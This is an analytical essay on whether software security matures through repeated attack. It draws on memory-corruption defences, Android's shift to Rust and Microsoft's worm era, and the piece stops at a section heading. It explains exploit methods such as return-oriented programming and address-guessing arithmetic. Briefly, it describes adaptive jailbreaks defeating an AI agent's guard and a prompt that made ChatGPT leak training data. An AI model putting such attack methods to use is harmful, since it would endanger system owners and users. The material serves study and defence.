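# How software security matures under attack, and whether machine learning follows the pattern

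## What the claim says and how to test it

Software security means keeping a program under its owner's control while other people try to take that control away. Large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider read private data, run commands or shut a machine down. Many security engineers believe that a technology becomes secure only after people have attacked it many times, because each attack exposes a weakness and gives somebody a reason to pay to fix it. Companies now release machine learning systems, such as chatbots and AI agents, with known weaknesses, and some commentators expect repeated attacks to make them more secure in the same way.

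An episode from the summer of 2025 shows the usual sequence of attack, repair and renewed attack. Organisations use Microsoft's SharePoint Server to store and share documents on their own machines. In May, according to Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities*, researchers demonstrated two flaws that let them run their own code on a server, and Microsoft released fixes for both in its July round of updates. Attackers found ways past the fixes. On 19 July, in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft warned customers of active attacks on flaws that the July update had only "partially addressed", and by 21 July it had published fuller updates for every supported version. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) traces attempts to exploit the original flaws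 back to at least 7 July and reports that from 18 July one group was installing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

This episode could support the claim, since the attacks forced Microsoft to replace a weak fix with a stronger one within days. It could also count against the claim, since attackers still got in after a demonstration in May and an official fix in July. Testing the claim therefore requires many cases over a longer span of years.

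### The claim and the people who make it

Marcel Böhme's *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) states the claim most carefully. Böhme argues that nobody can guarantee a program is free of flaws, for two reasons. First, engineers do not know every property that a secure system must have. For example, processor designers built chips that guess which instructions a program will need and run them early, and someone noticed only later that the timing of this work can leak secrets. Second, any proof of security concerns a model of the system, while the attacker faces the real machine, so a fault in the processor can defeat a program proved correct.

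Böhme proposes treating each successful attack as a counterexample. Defenders should find out exactly why their existing tools missed it and extend those tools to catch the most general version of the attack, rather than only patching the hole the attacker used. With enough repetitions, the defences should approach a point where nobody can find a new counterexample at reasonable cost.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier expects a faster version of the process to have a similar outcome. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he cites 271 flaws that Mozilla found in its Firefox browser with the help of an AI model. Mozilla fixed them, so they "will never again be available to attackers". Schneier expects a dangerous period first, because many devices cannot receive updates, many owners do not install them, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems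 to be easier than finding and fixing one. In April 2026 Anthropic, which built the model, drew a comparable lesson from fuzzers, programs that feed software a stream of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, but projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run them to protect widely used open-source code.

An older, related claim concerns openness. Some advocates of open-source software hold that many readers will find the bugs in published code. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the opponent knows a system's design and lacks only the key, as Ross Anderson notes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

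Attacks make software more secure only if somebody notices the attack and works out its cause, the owner has a reason to pay for a repair, the repair fixes the cause, and users install it. Repairs also have to remove flaws faster than new releases add them. With MD5, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, the process stalled because users did not switch to something better. According to a student, Ege Cakar, who wrote up a Harvard lecture by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, MD5 appeared in 1991, researchers published a partial attack in 1993, and by 2004 they could produce two files with the same fingerprint in an hour on a cluster of computers. MD5 remained widely used, and in 2012 investigators discovered Flame, malware whose makers had exploited the weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

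### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use to make the system do something its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gives each one a CVE number (for "common vulnerabilities and exposures"), and engineers often call the vulnerability itself a CVE. The SharePoint flaws of May 2025 are CVE-2025-49704 and CVE-2025-49706, and the two that surfaced in July have separate numbers. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers learn of before a fix exists.

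A patch is a change that repairs a program already in use. Many patches are point fixes, which remove one vulnerability and leave others of its kind in place. A structural defence changes the design so that a whole class of vulnerabilities disappears or becomes useless to attackers. For example, some programming languages stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory allocated to it.

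Any statement about security also assumes a threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what they want and what they can reach. For machine learning, it matters especially whether the threat model lets the attacker respond to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard stopped nearly all attempts of a fixed kind to draw harmful answers from an AI agent, but failed about one time in three once the attacker could revise each attempt based on the last.

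Most of this vocabulary originally described programs that people wrote. An engineer can usually trace an exploit in such a program to particular lines, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted to produce the right outputs on a set of examples, and no line in it corresponds to the mistake. Its developer can train it further on examples of the attack or put a filter around it, but neither step reveals which other inputs would have the same effect. Cakar also wrote up a guest lecture in which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, described how ChatGPT emitted passages of its training data when a user had it repeat one word many times. A monitor that cuts off long repetitions then blocked the exploit, but the vulnerability remained because the model could still reproduce its training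 data and another prompt might make it do so.

### Four meanings of maturity

Engineers call a technology mature when successful attacks on it are rare or require substantial resources, its owners repair it quickly, and sound tests support their security claims. A technology can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

The most obvious gain is that fewer flaws remain. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so the evidence for this gain is always indirect.

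The cost of a successful attack can rise even while flaws stay plentiful. Böhme imagines a phone maker whose restrictions outsiders keep breaking for two decades. Some of the maker's countermeasures are general and lasting, even though the record looks like constant failure from outside. The ability to read and write the memory of the phone's core software was once enough for a full break, but now it only begins "a year-long journey". In 2010, a Microsoft engineer proposed a similar test in *You don't have to be faster than the bear*. Under this test, software is insecure if an attacker can break it for less than the value of what it protects, and otherwise it is good enough for now. This can change because cheaper attack tools can make a product insecure without any change in the product.

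Fast repair is another separate achievement. It benefits users, but it is not evidence about how many flaws the code still holds. The developers of React (2025), a library for building web pages, received reports of two new flaws on 3 and 4 December 2025, from researchers who were probing the patch for a critical flaw of the week before. They published fixes on 11 December, eight days after the first report. On the same day they found a case that the fixes had missed, and they patched further cases on 26 January 2026. They wrote that such follow-up discoveries are generally "a sign of a healthy response cycle".

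Finally, evaluation methods can improve while defences do not. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told an audience of AI safety researchers that he could judge any new defence of an image classifier within two days, because the mathematics used to train the classifier can also be used to search for its errors. Yet after some 9,000 papers, progress on the standard test had flattened out. He thought the position was worse for language models, since nobody knew how to test their defences with the same confidence. Standards also differ between fields. In the Harvard lecture, Carlini noted, half in jest, that cryptographers treat a system as secure if breaking it takes 2^128 steps and as broken if it takes only 2^127, which is still far beyond any computer. He suggested that the corresponding bar for security in machine learning is an attack that works half the time.

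### Three accounts of what drives improvement

If attacks drive improvement, security should rise after waves of attack, rise most in the systems attackers hit hardest, and stay higher after attackers move on.

A rival view is that software becomes secure mainly through good design, and that patching it afterwards contributes little. The classic source is a 1972 report, quoted by Aspen Digital, which says that if a system was designed without security, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". McGraw (2002) criticised the "penetrate-and-patch" habit of fixing problems only after someone has exploited them in the field, arguing that it treats symptoms and ignores the root cause.

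Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, apply the argument to language models. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and only afterwards train it to refuse harmful requests. Williams-King and colleagues consider the refusal training a retrofit, and the model can act on many more inputs than that training can cover. They add that bloggers can devise and maintain working attacks on current models, whereas a defence takes substantial effort and protects poorly against other types of attack. A defender in that position cannot win by responding to each attack in turn, and has to put a lot of effort at the start into something that changes how much effort attack and defence require.

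Good design is also expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite older figures of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines for ordinary professional code, compared with 0.01 for a NASA program of 400,000 lines that cost about $30 million a year. At those rates, the NASA program would have around 4 bugs, while an ordinary program of the same length would have between 6,000 and 20,000. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but the gap is wide enough to show how much the way software is built matters before anyone attacks it.

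These two accounts are hard to tell apart because a redesign often follows a wave of attacks. On the blog Freedom to Tinker, McGraw described how languages designed with security in mind, such as Java, make the arms race jump a level, so that old problems matter less to the next generation of systems. Suppose a company adopts such a language after ten years of break-ins. Someone who credits attacks will say the break-ins brought about the change, while someone who credits design will say ten years of patches had failed. To decide between them, we need to know whether successful attacks were already becoming rarer or more expensive before the redesign, and whether anyone else reached the same security without the break-ins.

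Attackers and defenders may also both adapt, so that neither gains for long. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes the field as a game of cat and mouse in which every defence meets a more sophisticated attack. It notes that for several years outsiders broke the restrictions on each new iPhone within a few weeks. Böhme tells a very similar story as a success, because the price of each break went up. Such a record therefore supports the arms-race view if one counts the breaks, but the view that attacks improve security if one measures their price.

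Lenny Zeltser's *The Eternal Cycle of Cybersecurity* compares attackers and defenders to predator and prey. When criminals began renting out ransomware, for example, organisations invested in backups, and the criminals turned to stealing data and using it to extort their victims. Zeltser thinks the sensible aim is equilibrium, and on this view a company that blocks every attack is spending too much on defence.

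*Software Security Economics* measures the arms race between attackers and defenders using the records of Mozilla's programs and two Apache web servers. If defenders are gaining, attackers must work harder to maintain their supply of exploits, and the time between successive fixes should lengthen according to a power law.

### A pool of flaws

A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws in a program, n the number that new code adds each year, and r the yearly rate at which people discover the flaws in the pool. Assume that developers fix every flaw that anyone finds. Then

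dU/dt = n − rU

The pool stops changing when discoveries match arrivals, which happens at U = n/r. If the pool starts at U₀, its size after t years is n/r + (U₀ − n/r)e^(−rt).

If a program starts with 1,000 flaws, gains 50 a year and has a discovery rate of 0.1, people at first find flaws at a rate of 100 a year, twice as fast as new ones arrive. The number of flaws falls to about 803 after five years and eventually settles at 500. Other arrival and discovery rates, again starting from 1,000 flaws, give the following results.

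| Case | n | r | Finds per year at the start | Pool after 5 years | Resting level | Finds per year at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 0.1 | 100 | 803 | 500 | 50 |
| Twice the search | 50 | 0.2 | 200 | 526 | 250 | 50 |
| Half the new flaws | 25 | 0.1 | 100 | 705 | 250 | 25 |
| No new code | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 607 | 0 | 0 |
| Very little search | 50 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,195 | 5,000 | 50 |

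Either doubling the search for flaws or halving the inflow of new ones through careful design brings the pool to the same steady level of 250, though doubling the search gets there sooner. The pool falls towards zero only if the program gains no new flaws. With very little search, the pool grows despite steady patching. This possibility is one reason the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubts that finding and patching flaws helps much.

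Among other simplifications, the model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. People tend to find the easy ones first, so r should drift downwards unless tools improve. The model also assumes that developers repair flaws promptly. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, starts from a similar equation and adds a limit on how many flaws an organisation can fix. In the table's case of doubled search, suppose that developers can repair only 120 flaws a year. Discoveries begin at 200 a year, and the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws grows to about 133 in just under four years before it starts to shrink. That backlog is dangerous if attackers find the same flaws. Faghani simulated 260 linked computer systems and found that, as discovery sped up, backlogs grew and attackers needed less time to compromise a fifth of the network, weighted by importance. These results depend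 on assumed values that Faghani did not fit to any real organisation.

For a trained model, the first question is whether repairs can ever exhaust its weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) contains a short proof that bears on this. If the number of possible attacks is finite, each one is eventually repaired, and no repair is ever lost, then the defence covers every attack after the last repair. If the list of attacks is infinite and the defence covers one more in each round, it eventually covers any given attack, but at every moment some other attack still works.

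There are finitely many prompts of limited length, but so many that the infinite case is probably the better guide, unless one repair can cover a great many prompts at once. The condition about lost repairs isn't guaranteed to hold either, since further training can weaken earlier repairs.

### Traps in the evidence

Counts of reported flaws are the easiest figures to obtain, but they depend on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws exist. In the table, doubling the search doubles the initial rate of reports and makes the pool shrink faster. The program with very little search has the fewest reports at the start, 10 a year, even though its pool is growing. Once a pool has stopped changing in size, the yearly count equals the number of new flaws, so 50 reports a year could come from a pool of 250, 500 or 5,000. Böhme warns that a system with many CVEs may be much more secure than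 a system with none.

A system that nobody attacks also looks secure. The Microsoft engineer observed in 2010 that the makers of little-used software can neglect security without consequence until the product becomes popular or provokes a capable attacker. The same may hold for very important targets. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the rarity of failures in public infrastructure more to potential attackers' restraint than to sound defences. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that US agencies say gained footholds in the networks of ports, energy and water systems for later use. When attacks are missing, Böhme suggests paying for them. A company can offer a bounty for reports of flaws, and if nobody claims it, the sum on offer is a minimum measure of the system's security.

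*The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, a newsletter by projectvail, states the claim outright and extends it to AI. It argues that personal computers, email, websites, messaging and search engines all began with little protection and acquired more as attacks multiplied. But every item on that list is still in daily use. Technologies that failed drop out of the record, so a list of survivors will tend to show attack followed by recovery whether or not attacks lead to better security. Barak's lecture gave different examples, all systems whose designers had relied on secrecy: the scrambling of DVDs, the A5/1 cipher in mobile phones and the master keys for airline luggage. Attackers defeated all three, and none became secure as a result.

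## Memory corruption and the defences built against it

Memory corruption provides the longest record for testing the claim. Attackers have exploited the same kinds of mistakes in C and C++ programs since at least 1988. Engineers have built a series of defences in response, and attackers have found ways around most of them.

When a program expects a short piece of input, such as a user name, it reserves a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, to hold it. The C language does not check that the input fits. In a buffer overflow, input longer than the buffer overwrites neighbouring memory. That memory often includes a return address, which records where the program should continue once it has finished its current task, so an attacker who overwrites it can choose what the program does next. C programs are also prone to use-after-free, in which a program gives back a block of memory and later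 uses it again, although by then the block may hold data that the attacker supplied.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. It entered some machines through a buffer overflow in fingerd, a service that told callers who was using a machine. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Eugene Spafford (1988) traced the flaw to a standard C routine that reads a line of input without checking its length. The worm also guessed passwords and abused a debugging feature in a mail program, so it would have spread to some machines even without the flaw in fingerd. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford (2003) estimated that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet.

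Researchers at Berkeley posted patches for all the flaws within little more than a day, but institutions moved more slowly. The GAO (1989), which audits the US government for Congress, found that nobody was responsible for coordinating a response across the internet, that vendors were sometimes slow to repair known flaws, and that some sites did not install the repairs they had. A meeting of experts that November recommended a permanent crisis centre. None had been set up by 29 November, when an intruder broke into a machine on a US military network through a flaw in old file-transfer software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*, CERT grew out of the worm incident, but Spafford's chronology suggests that the worm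 alone did not prompt DARPA to act.

CERT is good evidence for the claim, since two attacks within a month produced an institution that was still operating 15 years later. The record on buffer overflows is much worse. In 1988 Spafford observed that experienced C programmers knew the unchecked routines were dangerous but kept using them, and that the forthcoming C standard would preserve them. He recommended replacement routines that require the programmer to state a limit. The most famous attack of its time led to a fix for the specific flaw in fingerd but did not address buffer overflows in general, and in 2003 Spafford wrote that programmers had since produced hundreds of these vulnerabilities.

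### Canaries, non-executable memory and code reuse

Since nobody could find every overflow, engineers tried to make overflows useless to attackers. One early defence, the stack canary, is a secret random number that sits between a program's buffers and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address changes the canary on the way. The program checks the number before using the return address, and stops if the number is wrong. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a survey of attacks and defences, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) put the slowdown at under 1 per cent, which helps to explain why canaries became common. But canaries only detect attacks that change them. Some bugs let an attacker write directly to a chosen location and skip the canary, and others reveal the contents of memory, including the canary.

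Early exploits usually worked by sending a program machine instructions disguised as input and then redirecting the program to run them. Non-executable memory prevents this by letting a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but never both. Modern processors enforce this rule in hardware with almost no slowdown. Browsers and other programs that generate code as they run need exceptions, which attackers have also exploited.

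Attackers then stopped injecting their own code and reused code already in memory. The simplest attacks redirected the program to a function in the standard C library that runs system commands. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that attackers did not need whole functions. Any large program contains thousands of short runs of instructions that end in a return, and an attacker who controls the return addresses can chain these fragments together, a technique called return-oriented programming. Szekeres and colleagues note that the C library usually contains enough fragments to carry out any computation. Non-executable memory does not prevent this, because every instruction in the chain is legitimate code run in an unintended order.

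### The arithmetic of address randomisation

An attacker who wants to reuse code must know where it is. Address randomisation places the parts of a program at random positions each time it starts, so an address that works on one machine fails on another. The PaX project published a version for Linux in 2001, before Shacham's general method but after the first attacks that reused library functions.

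The strength of the defence depends on how many positions there are. Suppose the computer chooses among N = 2^n positions, where n is the number of random bits, and keeps its choice throughout the attack. The attacker tries the positions one at a time. The right one is equally likely to come up anywhere in the list, so the chance of succeeding on exactly the t-th try is 1/N, and the expected number of tries is

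(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 ≈ 2^(n−1)

This gives about 32,768 guesses for 16 bits and about 134 million for 28 bits. If the computer instead picks a new position after every wrong guess, the attacker can no longer rule any positions out. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/N, so the expected number of guesses is N, or 2^n. Picking a new position after every guess therefore only doubles the attacker's expected work, the same as adding one bit.

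Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested the defence on Apache, a widely used web server, running on 32-bit Linux with PaX. They planted an overflow in Apache, modelled on a real one in an Oracle product. The attack had to guess 16 random bits. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, and Apache started a replacement with the same layout. Over ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds. The average works out to about 150 guesses a second, the rate used in the last column of the table for larger numbers of bits.

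| Random bits | Expected guesses, fixed layout | Expected guesses, new layout each time | Average time at the 2004 rate, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

A 32-bit system could randomise at most about 20 bits of an address without major changes to how it managed memory. Shacham and colleagues concluded that randomisation on such machines did little more than slow the spread of worms, and they recommended moving to 64-bit processors, which have at least 40 bits available. They judged 28 bits sufficient to defeat their attack, which would then take ten days and crash the server about 134 million times.

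Shacham and colleagues thought that watching for crashes would not be an adequate defence, at least with 16 bits of address randomisation. An administrator would have less than four minutes to diagnose the problem, which is too little time, and a monitor that shuts the server down automatically gives any attacker an easy way to take the site offline.

On the Dailydave mailing list, a contributor who signed as Brad objected that the experiment's test server accepted 150 simultaneous connections, which other services would not, and that such "optimum, unrealistic conditions" could not support a general conclusion about randomisation. The objection is fair for the 216-second figure. If speed is proportional to the number of connections, the attack would have taken about 36 minutes against a server that allowed 15. That is still too short to count as security, and the number of connections does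 not change the formula for the number of guesses.

More random bits made addresses too hard to guess, but they do not help when a second flaw reveals an address. Such leaks became easier to exploit as browsers and document viewers began to run scripts, since a script can read the leaked address and adjust the attack as it runs. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against products including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash, that defeated both non-executable memory and randomisation by combining a leak with reused code.

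### Two remedies that looked unrealistic in 2013

By 2013, attackers could get past every protection in wide use. Researchers had proposed much stronger defences, but according to Szekeres and colleagues, nobody deployed them, mostly because they slowed programs down or broke compatibility with existing code. Defences that slowed programs by more than about 10 per cent rarely came into wide use. One tool that checked every access against the bounds of its buffer slowed programs by 67 per cent on average, and adding protection against use-after-free raised the average slowdown to 116 per cent.

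Control-flow integrity was a compromise that slowed programs less. It adds a check before each indirect jump (one whose destination the program looks up in memory) to confirm that the destination is on a list worked out in advance. This limits where an attacker can send the program. The original version still added 16 per cent to running time on average and 45 per cent at worst. Its lists are also approximate, so an attacker may find a wrong destination that the check allows.

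An attacker may also change an ordinary value, such as the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, without altering any jumps. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack. The program does what the attacker wants while following its normal course, so checks on jumps will not detect the attack.

Szekeres and colleagues dismissed as unrealistic both adding new features to processors and rewriting software in languages that prevent memory errors. They ruled out rewriting because billions of lines of C and C++ were already in use and because operating systems need low-level control of the machine. Both remedies have since been adopted, at least in part, so the paper is now more useful for understanding why defences fail to spread than for judging which ones are possible.

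Apple began shipping phones with pointer authentication in 2018, according to its *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025). The processor attaches a short cryptographic signature to a stored address and checks it before use, so an attacker who overwrites the address also has to forge the signature. Apple calls the method a strong success but concedes that its first version could leak a valid signature through the timing of instructions that the processor ran early, on a guess.

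Arm, whose designs most phone processors follow, published a specification for memory tagging in 2019. The processor gives each block of memory a secret tag, and any request to use the block must carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch and the program stops. A block also gets a new tag when the system reuses it, which catches use-after-free. Like canaries and random addresses, the tags protect only while they stay secret. Researchers have published two attacks, StickyTags and TikTag, that recover tags on Google's Pixel phones through the same kind of timing leak. Apple, which has an interest in the comparison, cites both attacks to argue that its own design is better.

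### Memory Integrity Enforcement and its first public bypass

Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version of tagging and spent about five years building a defence around it. That defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It has three parts. The software that allocates memory keeps different types of data in separate areas, which makes it hard for an attacker to place one kind of object on top of another. Tagging protects small blocks inside each area, and the processor checks tags at the moment of access, leaving no delay for an attacker to exploit. Further measures keep the tags secret, including from timing attacks.

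Apple deliberately used the process that the claim describes when it tested its design. From 2020 to 2025 an internal team attacked the design, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips, so that engineers could remove whole methods of attack before release. The team also tried to revive real exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities, each of which takes the attacker one step further. Apple reports that the team could not rebuild any of these chains, even by swapping in new bugs. The team also examined the recent flaws that it thought most likely to survive, which made the test better than a replay of old attacks. But the team worked for the company that sells the system, and nobody could say how much that mattered until others had tried to attack it.

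Within eight months, in May 2026, a small security company called Calif announced what it believes is the first public exploit to corrupt the memory of the macOS kernel, the core of the Mac's operating system, on a machine with the new protection switched on. One of its researchers found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, and that human experts did much of the work of getting past the new defence.

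The exploit uses two vulnerabilities and is a data-only attack, the type that Szekeres and colleagues had described 13 years earlier. Calif withheld the details until Apple could ship fixes. *Pardon MIE?* (2026), an outside analysis by ironPeak, links the exploit to Apple's fix for CVE-2026-28952, an arithmetic error in a trusted routine that is allowed to write to the kernel's otherwise read-only records. If ironPeak has identified the right flaw, the attackers misused the routine's legitimate write access, which memory tagging is not designed to prevent.

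The bypass gives an attacker full control of a Mac, but only if they can already run programs on it from an ordinary user account. The spyware that Apple had in mind must first get into a phone from outside. Calif writes that the protection "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and that its purpose is to make exploitation more expensive.

### What an exploit costs

If the defences are meant to make attacks expensive, prices are the natural measure of their success. Apple states that spyware chains cost "millions of dollars" and that buyers use them against a very small number of people. It also says it has never seen a successful, widespread malware attack on the iPhone. In 1988, a graduate student working alone reached up to a tenth of the internet, whereas an attacker now needs several flaws that work together and a large budget to break into a single well-protected phone.

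A price in the millions shows that attacks on iPhones are expensive, but not how much any one defence added to the price. Measuring that would require prices for the same kind of exploit before and after the defence appeared, and even then a rise could have other causes. Governments may have more money to spend on spyware, or a seller may charge extra for exclusivity. Bounties are easier to find out about, but they are biased because the company sets the amount. An unclaimed bounty is informative only if capable people knew about it and thought the sum worth their time. Prices for exploits against the most secure phones also reveal little about ordinary servers and office software, where a free, old exploit may still work.

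Labour is a second component of cost, and it can fall quickly. Calif went from bugs to a working exploit in six days, against a defence that took Apple five years to build. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Apple had to block every route on every device while Calif needed only one. Calif's researchers were also experts, whose time is expensive. Still, if AI models reduce the work of finding suitable bugs, the price of an exploit can drop even though the defence is no weaker. Apple designed its protection to make attackers start again with new bugs whenever one step fails, which costs them less if new bugs are cheap to find.

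### Android and the change of language

The defences described so far try to limit the damage from memory errors, whereas memory-safe languages prevent most of the errors. Some of these languages check that each access stays within the buffer and release memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Rust, which began at Mozilla, enforces most of its rules before the program runs, so it can offer nearly the same control and speed as C++.

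Google has published the best evidence on what the change achieves. Its engineers had spent years patching software, adding mitigations such as canaries and control-flow integrity, and automating the search for flaws. Google (2024) credits its OSS-Fuzz service with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities, since fixed, in 850 open-source projects. Memory errors were still the largest problem. Google estimates that they account for about 70 per cent of severe flaws in code written in unsafe languages and 75 per cent of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits (ITPro, *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development’s memory safety*).

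Around 2019, the team behind Google's phone operating system, Android, began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors caused 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Google (2024) reported in September 2024 that the share had fallen to 24 per cent, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 it fell below 20 per cent for the first time.

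Google says the share could fall so far while most of the code was still unsafe because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, as people find and fix the flaws in old code over time. The model of a pool of flaws, dU/dt = n − rU, gives the size of this effect. Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, which corresponds to a discovery rate r of 0.4 a year. If no new flaws arrive, e^(−0.4 × 5), or about 13.5 per cent, of the pool remains after five years, so five-year-old code should have roughly 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google gives the same figure for lifetimes observed in Android and its Chromium browser project, and a lower figure of 3.4 for lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software. In the model, the change of language reduced n, the rate at which new flaws arrive, while ordinary bug-fixing removed existing ones.

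Google reports that the absolute number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, and it projected 36 for the whole of 2024. The share therefore did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw had become more common. Google also acknowledges that it was improving the safety of its C and C++ code over the same years, which may explain why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. So the language was not the only cause of the fall, but the timing and size of the fall make it the most likely main one.

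The comparison of flaws per line shows a larger difference but rests on less evidence. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, and the Rust code is young, so people have had less time to find others. But even if the Rust code contained 50 more undiscovered memory vulnerabilities, it would have about 10 per million lines, around a hundred times fewer than the older code.

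The single case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component. It occurred in unsafe Rust, the roughly 4 per cent of the code in which programmers switch off some of the language's guarantees to work with hardware or with other languages. A mitigation from the years of patching and hardening covered this gap in the structural defence. Android's memory allocator had placed forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash and could not have given an attacker control. Engineers fixed the bug before release.

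### Did the attacks produce the improvement?

People did not need attacks to discover either memory-safety vulnerabilities or a remedy for them. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) dates the first report of such vulnerabilities to 1972, 16 years before the Morris worm. Languages that check bounds were also familiar well before Android adopted one, and by 2002 researchers had built CCured and Cyclone, which brought such checks to C. Szekeres and colleagues thought both systems impractical for large programs because programmers would have had to annotate their existing code.

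Memory safety has become more practical since 2013, when a defence that slowed programs by 10 per cent had little chance of adoption. Rust gave programmers a safe language that was fast enough for an operating system, and Android's engineers found that they could leave the old code alone. Rust requires training and new tools at the start, but then appears to make the work faster. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers have to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

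Attacks still partly explain the change. Google attributes the 2019 decision to the rising cost and complexity of managing memory vulnerabilities, and much of that cost exists because people exploit them. Without exploits, buffer overflows would just cause occasional crashes, and few companies would change languages over them. But if attacks were enough on their own, the change should have come much sooner, since attackers were active throughout the 31 years between the Morris worm and Android's decision.

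The hardware defences owe more to attackers. Designers learned from return-oriented programming that they had to protect addresses as well as code, and from leaks that random secrets need protection too. Apple's engineers built their system around the methods that spyware companies had used. Microsoft, too, adopted canaries, non-executable memory and randomisation only after a series of worms had hit Windows. In these cases attacks shaped defences that made the next exploit harder, but new memory errors kept appearing. On Android they began to decline when programmers stopped writing new code in the languages that allowed them.

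## Microsoft after the internet worms of 2001 to 2004

Between 2001 and 2004, a series of worms spread through Microsoft's products, and the company changed how it wrote, tested and patched software. On timing alone, few cases better fit the claim that software security matures under attack. It is harder to say which of the changes made Windows more secure, and why Microsoft needed another overhaul two decades later.

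### What the worms did

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through a buffer overflow that the security company eEye announced in June 2001. The first version, on 12 July, spread slowly because its author had mistakenly made every infected machine work through the same list of supposedly random addresses, so new copies mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours in *Code-Red*, and they cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for damage from Code Red and its successors.

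Many victims did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies usually leave their web servers on overnight, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and warnings of a second outbreak on 1 August, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day. Once the worm began to spread again, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent.

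Nimda followed in September 2001, attacking IIS among other targets. In January 2003 SQL Slammer struck Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. In practice the copies clogged the networks and slowed each other down, but they still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service.

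Blaster exploited a flaw in Windows itself in August 2003. Its author copied a working exploit that a researcher had published 16 days earlier. Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each recovering from Blaster and its variants, and the worm was still spreading a year later.

| Worm | Patch released | Main outbreak | Time to install the patch | Machines infected | Early doubling time |
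|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 days | 359,000 in 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| SQL Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | about 6 months | at least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | over 100,000 in a week | 9 minutes |

In all three cases, Microsoft had released a patch before the outbreak, so writing patches faster would have helped little unless users also installed them faster or fewer machines had been exposed.

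### How the worms changed the company

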